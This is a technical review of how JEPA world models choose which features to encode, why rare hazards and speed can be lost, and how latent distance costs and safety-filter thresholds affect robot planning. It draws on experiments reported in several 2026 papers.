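Suppose an encoder can use one free entry of its embedding to record either of two features. One is a shadow that moves steadily across the floor. The other is a warning light that is red or green at random in every frame, recorded as +1 or −1. If both give the entry a variance of 1, VICReg's variance penalty is the same for both. But the predictor can forecast the shadow exactly, while its best forecast for the light is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time. Recording the light adds 1 to the squared prediction error and recording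 the shadow adds nothing, so training favours the shadow.

LeCun wanted this behaviour for carpets and leaves. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin et al., 2024) also treats it as an advantage over methods that reconstruct the image. But the loss does not distinguish a warning light from a leaf. Kim states the general proposition that two situations can lead to the same distribution of future observations and still call for different actions.

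### Pendharkar's experiment

Pendharkar tested this in June 2026 with features that differ in whether the agent's actions change them and whether they determine the reward. A person in the warehouse robot's aisle is uncontrollable but relevant to the reward.

The images are 12 by 12 pixels. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the rest is a wave pattern that advances regularly. When the bit is relevant, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit. A separate setting controls predictability by changing the probability that an uncontrollable bit keeps its value in the next frame, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (no change). A relevant bit determines the reward at every probability, so Pendharkar could vary predictability while holding relevance constant.

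Pendharkar trained the same encoder design with different objectives and then used a linear probe to read the bit from the frozen embedding. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and Pendharkar counted 0.75 or more as retention. With the uncontrollable bits set to a coin toss, the accuracies were:

| Feature | Plain JEPA | JEPA given the actions | JEPA that also infers the actions | JEPA with reward | Pixel reconstruction |
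|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, relevant | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Controllable, irrelevant | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Uncontrollable, irrelevant | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Uncontrollable, relevant | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the objective that included reward kept the relevant features and no others. Reconstruction kept everything, which is easy with 144 pixels. The two values of 0.67 are unreliable because each is an average of three training runs, one of which reached 1.00 while the other two stayed near chance.

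The embeddings had not collapsed. Their effective rank, a measure of how many directions they use, was between 38 and 42. Increasing the embedding size from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised plain JEPA's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant bit only from 0.51 to 0.56. Reward labels helped far more. Accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1% of the recorded steps, 0.77 with 2%, which passes the threshold, and 1.00 with 5%. In a second environment, a small gridworld, plain JEPA again scored 0.51 and the version with reward scored 1.00, though the objectives that used actions varied more between runs and averaged up to 0.61.

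Another objective trained the encoder to infer which action the agent had taken. Its accuracy was 0.52 when the recorded actions were random but 1.00 when they mostly matched the bit. Recordings of a careful driver could help in the same way, because a model can't account for the braking without representing the pedestrian.

Pendharkar attributes the loss of the bit to its unpredictability. Results from a third environment, which varied how predictable the bit was, support this explanation. JEPA's accuracy there was 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was random. But JEPA also missed the controllable bit, which unpredictability doesn't explain. The agent's actions flip that bit, so a predictor that receives the action has enough information to forecast it. Perhaps the wave pattern, which covers 135 of the 144 pixels, offered enough predictable variation on its own. The experiment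 is good evidence that an encoder trained without rewards can miss a visible and decisive feature, but weaker evidence about the cause. Pendharkar doesn't claim that any large pretrained model has the same fault.

### A traffic light that predicts the traffic

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that it is a mistake to judge each feature's predictability in isolation. A traffic light may be unpredictable, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop, so a JEPA may do better by keeping both the light and the cyclist.

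They prove that an ideally trained encoder represents the set of features

S\* = argmax I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S))

where Y_t(S) stands for the values of the features in frame t, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The maximum is over sets that exactly fill the latent's capacity. The reasoning is that a penalty such as SIGReg fixes the distribution of the embeddings and hence the total information they carry. With that fixed, lowering the prediction error means that the current embedding tells the predictor more about the next one.

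The proof assumes that every encoder matches the Gaussian target and that forecast errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction. Das and Chaudhari's measurements of SIGReg suggest that the first assumption holds only roughly. If the second does not hold, training maximises a lower bound on the mutual information.

An equivalent rule is to choose the set that minimises

H(Y_{t+1}(S) | X_t) + I(X_t; Y_{t+1}(S) | Y_t(S))

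where X_t is the whole current image. The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is how uncertain the features' next values remain for someone who can see the whole image. The second, predictive leakage, is what the image reveals about those next values beyond what the chosen features reveal.

Suppose the latent can hold two bits, and a street scene contains a traffic light, a cyclist, a leaf and two shop signs. The light and the leaf change at random in every frame. The cyclist rides in the next frame if the light is green now. The signs differ between recordings but stay the same within each one.

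| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and leaf | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Cyclist and light | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Two shop signs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the leaf with the light lowers the total by a bit, even though the light is just as unpredictable. This is Levy and colleagues' main point. But encoding the signs gives the lowest total. An unpredictable light always adds uncertainty of its own, so the encoder drops it if the scene has enough static detail to fill the latent.

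Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, using an embedding of only three numbers so that features had to compete for space. In the first experiment, each frame contained two photographs and a light of 4 by 4 pixels that changed at random. One photograph was replaced at every step, and with probability q the light determined which one. As q rose from 0 to 1, probes recovered the light's state from the embedding more accurately, even though the light's future remained unpredictable.

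The second experiment used two pairs of photographs. Within each pair, a photograph could reappear in the other position in the next frame. When Levy and colleagues raised the probability of one such reappearance in the second pair from 60% to 100%, the encoder shifted from representing the first pair to representing the second, even though nothing about the first pair had changed. If real encoders behave like this, a hazard could disappear from the embedding because the training data gained an unrelated but highly predictable feature.

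A third experiment enlarged one group from 2 to 16 photographs, more than the embedding could hold. The encoder then represented the competing pair better in all three training runs, although the large group was as predictable as before.

These results suggest an indirect way to make an encoder keep information about a hazard. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, the encoder also kept more of a second photograph that the first helped to predict, though they ran this test only once per setting. Similarly, a loss for predicting when other cars brake could help an encoder keep information about the pedestrians they brake for. Giving the predictor the agent's actions should help the encoder keep information about whatever the agent affects, but Levy and colleagues have not tested this with real actions.

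Their theory and Pendharkar's account agree about a coin-toss bit that predicts nothing else in the picture, but they differ about hazards with visible consequences. When a child runs into a busy road, drivers brake, so representing the child helps a JEPA predict the rest of the scene. A person standing in an otherwise empty aisle changes nothing else that the camera sees, so representing that person gives no such help.

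### The bias towards slow features

The shop signs in the example illustrate a problem that researchers noticed early. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, trained JEPAs on a million short sequences of a moving dot with background noise. The embeddings recorded the dot's position well when the noise changed in every frame, but not when it stayed fixed within each sequence, even after separate tuning for each noise level.

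Sobal and colleagues explained this by describing a solution with zero loss, in which the encoder copies the background noise and ignores the dot. The noise is the same in the next frame, so a predictor that repeats its input is always right. The noise values are also independent and vary between sequences, which satisfies VICReg's variance and covariance penalties. They suggested that a JEPA trained on dashboard camera footage might similarly learn the pattern of the clouds and ignore the traffic.

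The bias remains in newer models. Levy and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by the Enigma Team in which even a small added pattern took up most of the latent if it stayed fixed within each sequence. When the pattern changed at every observation, the encoder ignored it. Karmann and colleagues found that LeWM kept the score in Pong but not the ball. This also fits Levy and colleagues' theory, because the score almost always stays the same from one frame to the next.

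Karmann and colleagues also probed for obstacles the player must avoid: a cactus in Dino, and moving bars and a moving cross in Golf. An error of 1 again means the probe does no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Cactus | Bars | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.296 |
| LeWM, default settings | 0.769 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| LeWM, tuned for each game | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
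| SMWM | 0.434 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| MotionJEPA, forecast five steps ahead | 0.243 | 0.262 | 0.348 |

Tuning LeWM for Dino lowered its average error over all features from 0.394 to 0.282 but almost removed the cactus from its representation. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the tuned encoder, which was worse at detecting the obstacle. SMWM, which learns by inferring the agent's actions, kept the ball that the player controls in Golf but lost both obstacles. MotionJEPA kept all three, but its forecasts, which a planner's guardrail has to use, had much larger errors.

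*H-JEPA* (2026) counters the bias with a term, weighted by |λ|, that rewards embeddings for changing over time. According to the paper's formula, training then favours encoding a feature over a fixed background when θ < |λ|, where θ is the unpredictable share of the feature's change from frame to frame. θ is 0 for a robot arm that follows its commands exactly, 1/2 for a coin toss and 1 for a random walk.

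This formula leaves only a narrow range of usable weights for a sudden hazard. If the hazard appears with probability a in each frame and disappears with probability b, θ is 1 − (a + b)/2. For a hazard that appears once in 1,000 frames and lasts about ten, θ is 0.95. The weight would have to exceed 0.95, but above 1 the term rewards every kind of change, including pure noise.

### Speed is missing from a single frame

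Some information is missing from the image itself. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) points out that LeWM and similar models are trained to predict the embedding of one frame. Without motion blur, a frame shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. A forklift rolling towards the robot and one rolling away can produce the same image, in which case any encoder gives them the same embedding.

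This also limits which goals a photograph can specify. A robot that stops at the goal and one that passes through it at full speed look identical at that moment, so both are the same distance from the goal embedding.

Zhang and colleagues tested LeWM's public weights in all four of its environments. Linear probes recovered position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but their R² for velocity was slightly below zero, no better than guessing the average. Probes that received three consecutive embeddings did no better. The theorem doesn't explain that result, since successive positions reveal velocity. Perhaps the errors in the recorded positions were larger than the movement between frames. LeWM still does well on Push-T because the simulator there damps motion so strongly that speed hardly matters.

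Their remedy, TI-JEPA, adds a second code computed from the differences between successive embeddings, and trains the model to predict both. They tested it on tasks that require stopping at the goal. With replanning, the average final distance from the goal was 0.29 for a pendulum, compared with 0.65 for a model that sees one frame at a time, and 0.18 for a pole balanced on a cart, compared with 0.49. TI-JEPA still succeeded in only 27% of attempts at the pendulum task, compared with 52% for a model with a recurrent memory, and in 20% of attempts at the pole task, compared with 12%. It didn't improve planning on Push-T.

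Encoders that process whole video clips can record motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that linear probes on large frozen encoders identified the direction of time with 80.8% accuracy and speed with 81.2% from V-JEPA's embeddings, compared with 65.3% and 73.5% for SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text. A guardrail that used a clip encoder could therefore detect an approaching forklift, but a goal photograph would still contain no information about speed.

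### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

Encoders used for text goals, such as CLIP, learn from captions, so their training does little to preserve details that captions seldom mention. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for the resulting failures, looking for pairs of images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The two images in each of these "CLIP-blind pairs" look clearly different to a person.

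The benchmark built from them has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference, including the presence of a particular feature, an object's condition, and the number of objects. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions. Since Tong and colleagues selected pairs on which CLIP fails, the benchmark doesn't measure how common such failures are. The search also couldn't find pairs that both CLIP and DINOv2 confuse.

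Later training has reduced the problem but not removed it. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning substantially improved on the original CLIP. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligned CLIP's embeddings with DINOv2's and gained 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points. *VisualScratchpad* (March 2026) still used pairs from the benchmark to study why vision-language models overlook such differences. A robot that scores its plans against the sentence "the aisle is clear" therefore needs to be tested directly on pictures of clear and blocked aisles.

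### A guardrail against a rare, sudden hazard

Suppose developers want the warehouse robot to stop when somebody steps out from behind a shelf. No encoder can represent the person until they are visible. After that, the guardrail works only if the encoder represents them and the predictor keeps them in its forecasts.

Training on prediction rewards the encoder very little for recording rare hazards. A hazard that is present in one frame out of 1,000 carries only about 0.011 bits of information per frame, so including it barely changes the mutual information in Levy and colleagues' criterion. Because the hazard would also take up very little of the encoder's capacity, the theory doesn't imply that a large encoder will drop it, only that the objective doesn't ensure it is kept.

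Large encoders produce much larger representations than the models in most of these experiments. According to *Probing the Latent World* (2026), V-JEPA 2 represents a short clip with 1,568 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, or about 1.6 million numbers, compared with LeWM's 192 per frame. There is also some evidence that these embeddings contain information about hazards. *RiskWorld* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2's features to identify risks in driving videos. Without them, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed risks and false alarms, fell from 63.0 to 50.6. But RiskWorld learns from labelled risks, and an average score doesn't show how well it would identify a kind of hazard that its labels leave out.

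The predictor can fail even if the encoder doesn't. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found that a world model trained mostly on routine driving can predict a harmless outcome when a collision is imminent, while the video still looks plausible. A guardrail that scored those forecasts would approve the dangerous action. Training on videos of real accidents, with more emphasis on other road users, improved the choice of actions in difficult scenarios. The paper also warns that predicting too many collisions would cause unnecessary braking.

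On this evidence, a guardrail shouldn't rely on a small encoder trained only on prediction. Better options are to add labelled hazards to the encoder's training or to use a separate safety encoder that works directly from the image, as in the maze experiment with the hidden block. Pixel reconstruction is not a reliable substitute because, as Mootz and colleagues note, it doesn't necessarily preserve safety-relevant information either. A distant person, for example, may cover very few pixels.

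### A test on a large model

Pendharkar suggests repeating the experiment with a pretrained encoder such as the one in V-JEPA 2 or DINO-WM. A test that could settle whether encoders keep the details that guardrails depend on would need four steps.

1. Make pairs of clips that are identical except for a hazard, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.
2. Train a probe on the frozen embeddings and test it on kinds of hazard that it hasn't seen. Train another network directly on the images to confirm that the hazard is visible.
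3. Apply the probe to the predictor's forecasts, starting from a frame that already shows the hazard.
4. Add the guardrail and count how often the hazard changes the robot's plan.

The last step is necessary because a system can recognise a hazard but hardly react to it. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted pedestrians and cars into driving scenes and compared the planned routes with and without them. In most cases, seeing the object didn't make the plan meaningfully safer. Two versions of the Alpamayo model recognised a standing pedestrian in their lane at similar rates, 60% and 56%. Two seconds ahead, making the pedestrian visible raised the older version's safety score by 35.7 points but the newer one's by only 15.9. These models don't plan with latent costs, but the same comparison would work for a planner that does.

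If the image network detects the hazards but the probe doesn't, the encoder has lost information about them or made it too hard to extract, and a guardrail trained on its embeddings is unlikely to work. If the probe detects the hazards in the current embeddings but not in the forecasts, the problem is in the predictor.

These steps would show whether a given model is safe to build on, but not whether unpredictability causes the losses. To test that, researchers would also have to vary the training data. They could take two copies of a public encoder and continue training each on a different version of the same footage, one in which people step out on a regular schedule and one in which they do so at random. If Pendharkar is right, the second encoder should represent the people worse. Levy and colleagues' theory also predicts that the gap will shrink if other vehicles in the footage stop for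 the people.

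## Whether a smaller distance between embeddings means being closer to the goal

A probe shows whether an embedding contains a fact, but not whether the planner's cost uses it. Researchers test this by comparing latent distances with real ones, or by giving the same frozen model a different cost and counting how often the planner succeeds.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, worked out how the two can come apart. They define the metric leverage of a direction in latent space as its average contribution to the squared distance between two random embeddings. Suppose that two of an embedding's 192 numbers record an object's position, the other 190 record unrelated things, and all of them vary equally, as SIGReg intends. A linear probe can read the position perfectly, yet the position supplies only 2/192 of the average squared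 distance, about 1%. If the numbers are independent and Gaussian, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared physical distance is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴ · d_q))

where d_z is the size of the embedding, d_q is how many of its numbers record the position, and α is their standard deviation relative to the others. Here ρ is 0.10, and halving α lowers it to 0.03. The probe works equally well in both cases because it can rescale the two numbers, while the planner's distance formula is fixed.

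### Distant goals in TwoRoom

Singh studied this problem in August 2026 with a model from *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, an independent reproduction of LeWM that Singh had published shortly before. The model's planner reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The squared distance between embeddings was a poor guide to the distance between positions, with a correlation of 0.43 over 7,140 pairs. The predictor was not the problem, since its error over 75 steps, three times the planner's horizon, was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The encoder had also kept the necessary information, enough for a linear probe to recover the dot's position with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 arena units.

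| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The latent distance levels off when the dot is about 80 units from the goal and falls slightly beyond about 120. The search depends only on the order of the costs, so even this small fall can make it rank moving away from a distant goal above moving closer. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

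Singh then replaced only the cost. One replacement used the linear probe to decode a position from each embedding and measured the distance between the two positions. It solved 44 of the 50 distant problems, up from 13. The other used the learned head described earlier, which estimates how many steps separate two states, and solved 49.

The learned head's cost has a correlation of 0.82 with straight-line distance, compared with 0.99 for the decoded position. Straight-line distance is the wrong quantity when a wall divides the rooms. If the dot is against the wall and the goal is just behind it, every step towards the door takes the dot farther from the goal, and a planner that looks only 25 steps ahead may stay where it is. The number of steps remaining, however, falls all along the route through the door. To check whether the head had learned this, Singh compared pairs of positions the same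 distance apart, some in one room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The head's cost was 24% higher across the wall, while the squared latent distance was 4% lower. The cost based on decoded position is the same for both kinds of pair by construction.

The difference between 44 and 49 is five problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the jump from 13. In this simple arena, a cost that measures proximity correctly already recovers most of the lost performance.

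### Why the learned cost did worse on the original weights

With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the ranking of the two new costs reversed. Using the decoded position as the cost solved 70% of the distant problems and using the learned head solved 34%, compared with 14% for the latent distance.

Singh attributes this to a less accurate predictor, whose one-step error was 0.410, compared with 0.116 in the reproduction. The planner scores imagined embeddings, but the head had learned only from embeddings of real frames. With the original weights, its average error was 10.4 frames on real embeddings and 18.0 on imagined ones. A nonlinear network can make large errors on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a linear map tends to degrade gradually. When Singh trained the head on imagined embeddings as well, the errors fell to 7.4 frames on real embeddings and 8.2 on imagined ones. The 34%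 was measured after this correction, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

The study covers one environment and four sets of weights, each from a single training run. Success on distant goals rose with the rank correlation between latent and true distance, from 14% at a correlation of 0.42 to 80% at 0.87. But the two better models also used a shorter image history and a different action format, and Singh could not separate these effects. The published figures don't support Singh's claim that long-range success is inversely related to prediction accuracy. The models with one-step errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829 solved 26%, 14% and 80% of distant goals, respectively.

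### Other tests of temporal costs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, provide independent support from three LeWM training runs. The directions that a linear probe uses to predict the dot's position account for only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared latent distance. Planning with those directions alone raised success from 1.7% to 90.8%, while planning with all the others left it at 1.7%. Expanding the search to 1,000 candidates per round with the original distance raised success only to 2.5%.

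The paper's own cost is a network that learns to predict the number of steps between two recorded states. It raised the success rate from 7.0% to 96.7% in the main test, and from 32.7% to 84.0% with PLDM in place of LeWM. When the network was trained on shuffled time labels, the planner never succeeded. For one of the three models, a network trained on pairs up to 50 steps apart reached 35.0% success, compared with 97.5% for one trained on whole episodes.

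These labels measure how long the recorded behaviour took to get from one state to another, which may be longer than the shortest possible time. In TwoRoom, the time gap closely tracks the length of the shortest feasible path, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The match would be worse in recordings of a robot that wanders or waits.

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, tested the idea on harder tasks. Given a starting frame and two later ones, their network learns only that the earlier of the two should be closer to the start. With LeWM frozen, average success across four environments rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. The gain was largest in a maze with a four-legged robot, from 18.0% to 58.7%, and smallest on Push-T, from 40.0% to 51.3%. Success on the cube task rose from 32.0% to 63.3%, but they also shortened the planning horizon there, so the cost may not account for the whole gain.

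Yu and Ye also tried applying the cost to every predicted state instead of only the last one or two, and success on the cube task fell to 4.0%. The arm has to approach and grasp the cube before it can move it, and they suggest that these necessary states can be far from the goal by the learned measure. LeCun's 2022 design adds up the cost over every predicted state, so it could have the same problem.

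*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* builds on the observation that raw latent distance often works when the agent is near the goal, so the agent first practises from nearby starting points. The method then trains a corrected cost on the order of the images along successful routes, and moves the starting points farther away. A person or sensor must report whether each attempt reached the goal.

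### The dispute over Push-T

Hu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between latent and physical distance in five environments. On Push-T, the correlation was only 0.13 for LeWM, although probes could accurately read the positions of the agent and block. It was 0.70 for DINO-WM on the same task.

Their remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWM's training loss. At each step it samples 4,096 pairs of frames and computes 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the squared latent distances and the squared distances between the simulator's true states. The planner and its cost formula stay the same. As a control, Hu and colleagues used the same state labels to train a model to predict the state from the embedding. This training makes the state easy to read from the embedding but doesn't require latent distances to reflect distances between states. The success rates below are averages over five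 search budgets and two training runs.

| Task | Correlation, LeWM | Correlation, control | Correlation, SCALE | Success, LeWM | Success, control | Success, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
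| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

In TwoRoom, SCALE gained ten points and the control gained almost nothing, which is good evidence that the distances were the problem. On Push-T, the control did as well as SCALE even though its correlation barely changed. A low correlation over all pairs therefore can't have been what limited LeWM on Push-T, at least for goals 25 steps away.

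Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Spoofing the Latent State*, a paper mainly about attacks that use altered images. Over 6.3 million pairs of Push-T scenes, the correlation was similarly weak, at 0.16. It was 0.57 among the closest 0.1% of pairs, 0.41 among the closest 5%, and 0.11 among the other 95%. Latent distance rises quickly as the block moves and then levels off. In an image 224 pixels wide, it reaches 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes when the block has moved 16 pixels, and 88% at 32 pixels. The block positions in two randomly chosen scenes usually differ by more than that, so such pairs dominate the overall correlation.

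The block's pose is in fact the main influence on the distance. When Bhosikar and colleagues copied only the block's pose from one scene into another, the change in the embedding reproduced 99% of the mean squared distance between the two scenes. Copying only the agent's position reproduced 44%. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap.)

Both measurements are sound, and the reply corrects how they were interpreted. LeWM's cost on Push-T is informative near the goal, where the standard test takes place, and nearly uninformative far from it. This is consistent with LeWM's success rate in an October 2026 study, which fell from 90.6% for goals 25 steps away to 43.3% at 50 steps and 12.8% at 100.

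### Distance along the curve

That study, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026), gives a geometric reason for the levelling off. The embeddings of real images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the latent space. A path that keeps turning in a limited space soon stops getting farther from its starting point and can come back close to it. Bhosikar and colleagues measured such turning on Push-T. As the block slides, the embedding at first moves in an almost constant direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 over 2 to 4 pixels, but by 32 pixels the similarity has fallen to 0.28.

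Curvature also clarifies Li and colleagues' result. In TwoRoom, only the dot's position changes from image to image, so the 99% of the distance that their linear probe didn't use must also depend on position, not on unrelated features. That dependence must be curved, so straight-line distance doesn't measure it accurately.

You et al. mapped the cost at every position in TwoRoom and found areas far from the goal where the cost was much lower than in the surroundings. In every failed attempt, the dot got stuck in one of these areas. For one of the goals they plotted, the rank correlation between cost and shortest-route length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole arena.

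Their Neighborhood Graph Cost measures distance along the surface.

1. Encode a random sample of the training images.
2. Connect two embeddings if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and use the distance between them as the length of the connection.
3. Compute the shortest route through the network between every pair.
4. During planning, attach the predicted embedding and the goal embedding to their four nearest points in the network. The cost is the length of the shortest route between them, or the ordinary distance if they are already neighbours.

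The encoder and predictor stay frozen. Nobody supplies labels, and the method doesn't even use the order of the frames.

| Task | Goal 25 steps away: latent distance | Goal 25 steps away: graph cost | Farthest goals: latent distance | Farthest goals: graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4% | 99.8% | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 99.6% | 99.4% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Cube | 47.6% | 57.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
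| Push-T | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.8% | 27.9% |

The farthest goals are 75 steps away in TwoRoom and 100 steps away elsewhere. Each figure comes from 300 problems, with the planner run three times on each.

You et al. ruled out two other explanations for the gain. To test whether the graph helped only by penalising predictions unlike any training image, they kept the attachment points but replaced the routes between them with straight lines. Success on the farthest TwoRoom goals fell from 94.6% to 41.3%. To test whether the graph was compensating for a poor predictor, they had the simulator compute the outcome of every candidate plan. Planning then reached 19% of those TwoRoom goals when it used the latent distance and 100% when it used the graph cost.

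Even with the simulator's perfect predictions, planning with the graph cost solved only 36% of the farthest Push-T problems. You et al. suspect that contact is the reason. A gripper holding a cube looks almost the same as one a few millimetres away from it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. The graph connects states whose embeddings are close, even if the robot can't get from one to the other, so a thin barrier with similar views on both sides could create a false shortcut. The start and goal images also came from episodes used to train LeWM, so the results don't show how well the graph works in an unfamiliar scene.

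*LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports that the levelling off seen with LeWM also occurs with DINO-WM in TwoRoom, although Hu and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.85 for DINO-WM.

### One-way changes

Singh's learned head, Yu and Ye's metric and the graph all give the same distance from A to B as from B to A. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) objects that whether a robot can get from one state to another depends on the direction and the number of steps available. It trains a head on ordered pairs of states and a step budget, with labels taken from the order of frames in recordings.

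Direction matters for safety because much damage is irreversible. One push can knock a glass off the edge of a table and break it. Frames from before and after the fall are only a few steps apart, so a symmetric temporal cost assigns a small distance between the two states. If the goal photograph shows the glass intact, the broken state may therefore have a low cost, even though no sequence of actions can restore the glass.

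### When the embedding is too imprecise

The costs above help when the embedding already contains the needed fact. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki describe a task where the embedding doesn't capture that fact precisely enough. A robot stacking cubes must finish with its hand within 2 cm of the goal position. A linear probe on LeWM's embeddings located the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm. For three frozen pretrained encoders, the error was between 2.1 and 4.0 cm.

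Hara and Suzuki therefore trained LeWM with an extra network so that the quantities in the success criterion could be read from both the encoder's and the predictor's outputs. They discarded this network after training and planned with plain latent distance. In 2,000 trials per task, supervising every quantity in the criterion raised success by 5.1 points on stacking (from 30.1%), 3.4 points on the cube task (from 68.5%) and 3.5 points on Push-T (from 91.5%). It made no significant difference on a fourth task, inserting a coffee pod, although supervising only the pod's position added 3.9 points.

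Supervising only some of the quantities could make the planner worse at tasks that depend on the others. On the stacking task, training on the hand's position alone cut the probe's error to 0.14 cm, well inside the tolerance. Success rose by 5.9 points on trials where only the hand had to move, but fell by 8.2 points on trials where the robot also had to move a cube. Training on the cube's position alone had the opposite effect. A more accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee a better cost, and a designer who supervises only the most obvious quantity may reduce success on tasks that depend on the rest. Each result comes from one training run, and the method failed with a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder.

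### Labels, and thresholds in latent units

The remedies differ in how much somebody has to measure.

| Remedy | What it needs besides images and actions | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph cost (You and colleagues) | Nothing | The cost |
| Temporal cost (Singh; Li and colleagues; Yu and Ye) | The order or timing of frames in recordings | The cost |
| Expanding curriculum | Whether each attempt reached the goal | The cost |
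| Decoded position (Singh) | Positions for a few hundred images | The cost |
| SCALE (Hu and colleagues) | The true state of each training frame | The encoder |
| Success-criterion loss (*Supervise What Decides Success*) | Every physical quantity in the criterion | The encoder and predictor |

A planner can get a much better goal cost without human labels, provided the encoder has kept the relevant facts. A goal cost only has to rank the candidates correctly. A guardrail has to meet a stricter requirement because it compares a number with a threshold, and that threshold has to mean the same thing wherever the robot is.

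Plain latent distance doesn't have that property. Suppose a guardrail on Singh's model must keep the dot at least 20 latent units from the embedding of a forbidden place. The mean latent distance is 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 arena units away and 19.9 for positions 150 to 300 units away, so the guardrail would block many harmless plans on the far side of the arena. A threshold of 17 would mostly avoid this, but the guardrail would then trigger only when the dot was already close. On Push-T, the physical distance that a threshold corresponds to also depends on which object moves. Bhosikar and colleagues found that a one-pixel move shifts the embedding by 0.82 on average for the block and 0.28 for the agent. A threshold that keeps the agent 5 pixels from a forbidden position would therefore let the block come within about 2 pixels of one, and a threshold that keeps the block 5 pixels away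 would stop the agent at about 15.

Labels can give a latent threshold a physical meaning. In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues labelled pairs of images as similar if the car's positions were within a chosen radius, and set the threshold from those pairs. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, but the car still entered the forbidden area in 8% to 12% of runs. Labels also improved the distance measure. The filter's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 75.5% with raw similarity between embeddings and 94.2% with an extra network trained on positions.

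Engineers can also calibrate a filter with labelled hazards instead of distances. By the theorem in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, limiting the chance of accepting a hazardous action to 1% requires at least 99 labelled hazards that were not used in training. The limit holds on average for any score, even a bad one, as long as future hazards resemble the labelled ones. But a filter with a bad score typically refuses more safe actions. A better distance measure can therefore help the filter refuse fewer safe actions, but engineers still need labelled hazards to set the threshold.

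## Whether a goal keeps its meaning when the encoder is retrained

A threshold set using labelled hazards is valid only for the encoder that embedded them. Developers may have good reasons to keep training that encoder, for example when a robot moves to a new building. Further training can change an image's embedding, which is known as representation drift.

LeCun's 2022 architecture has this problem because its immutable intrinsic cost is computed from the output of a perception module that keeps learning. In the comments on *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes asked how the two could work together and wrote, "I'm confused about how this is supposed to work."

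Leventov answered that mutability is a matter of degree, since a module that engineers revise only between versions of a system is also learning, just very slowly. This was the reasoning behind the proposal to update the world model slowly. Leventov thought the upper levels of the model's hierarchy might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time, because people at large would need at least that long to adjust to a new kind of mind.

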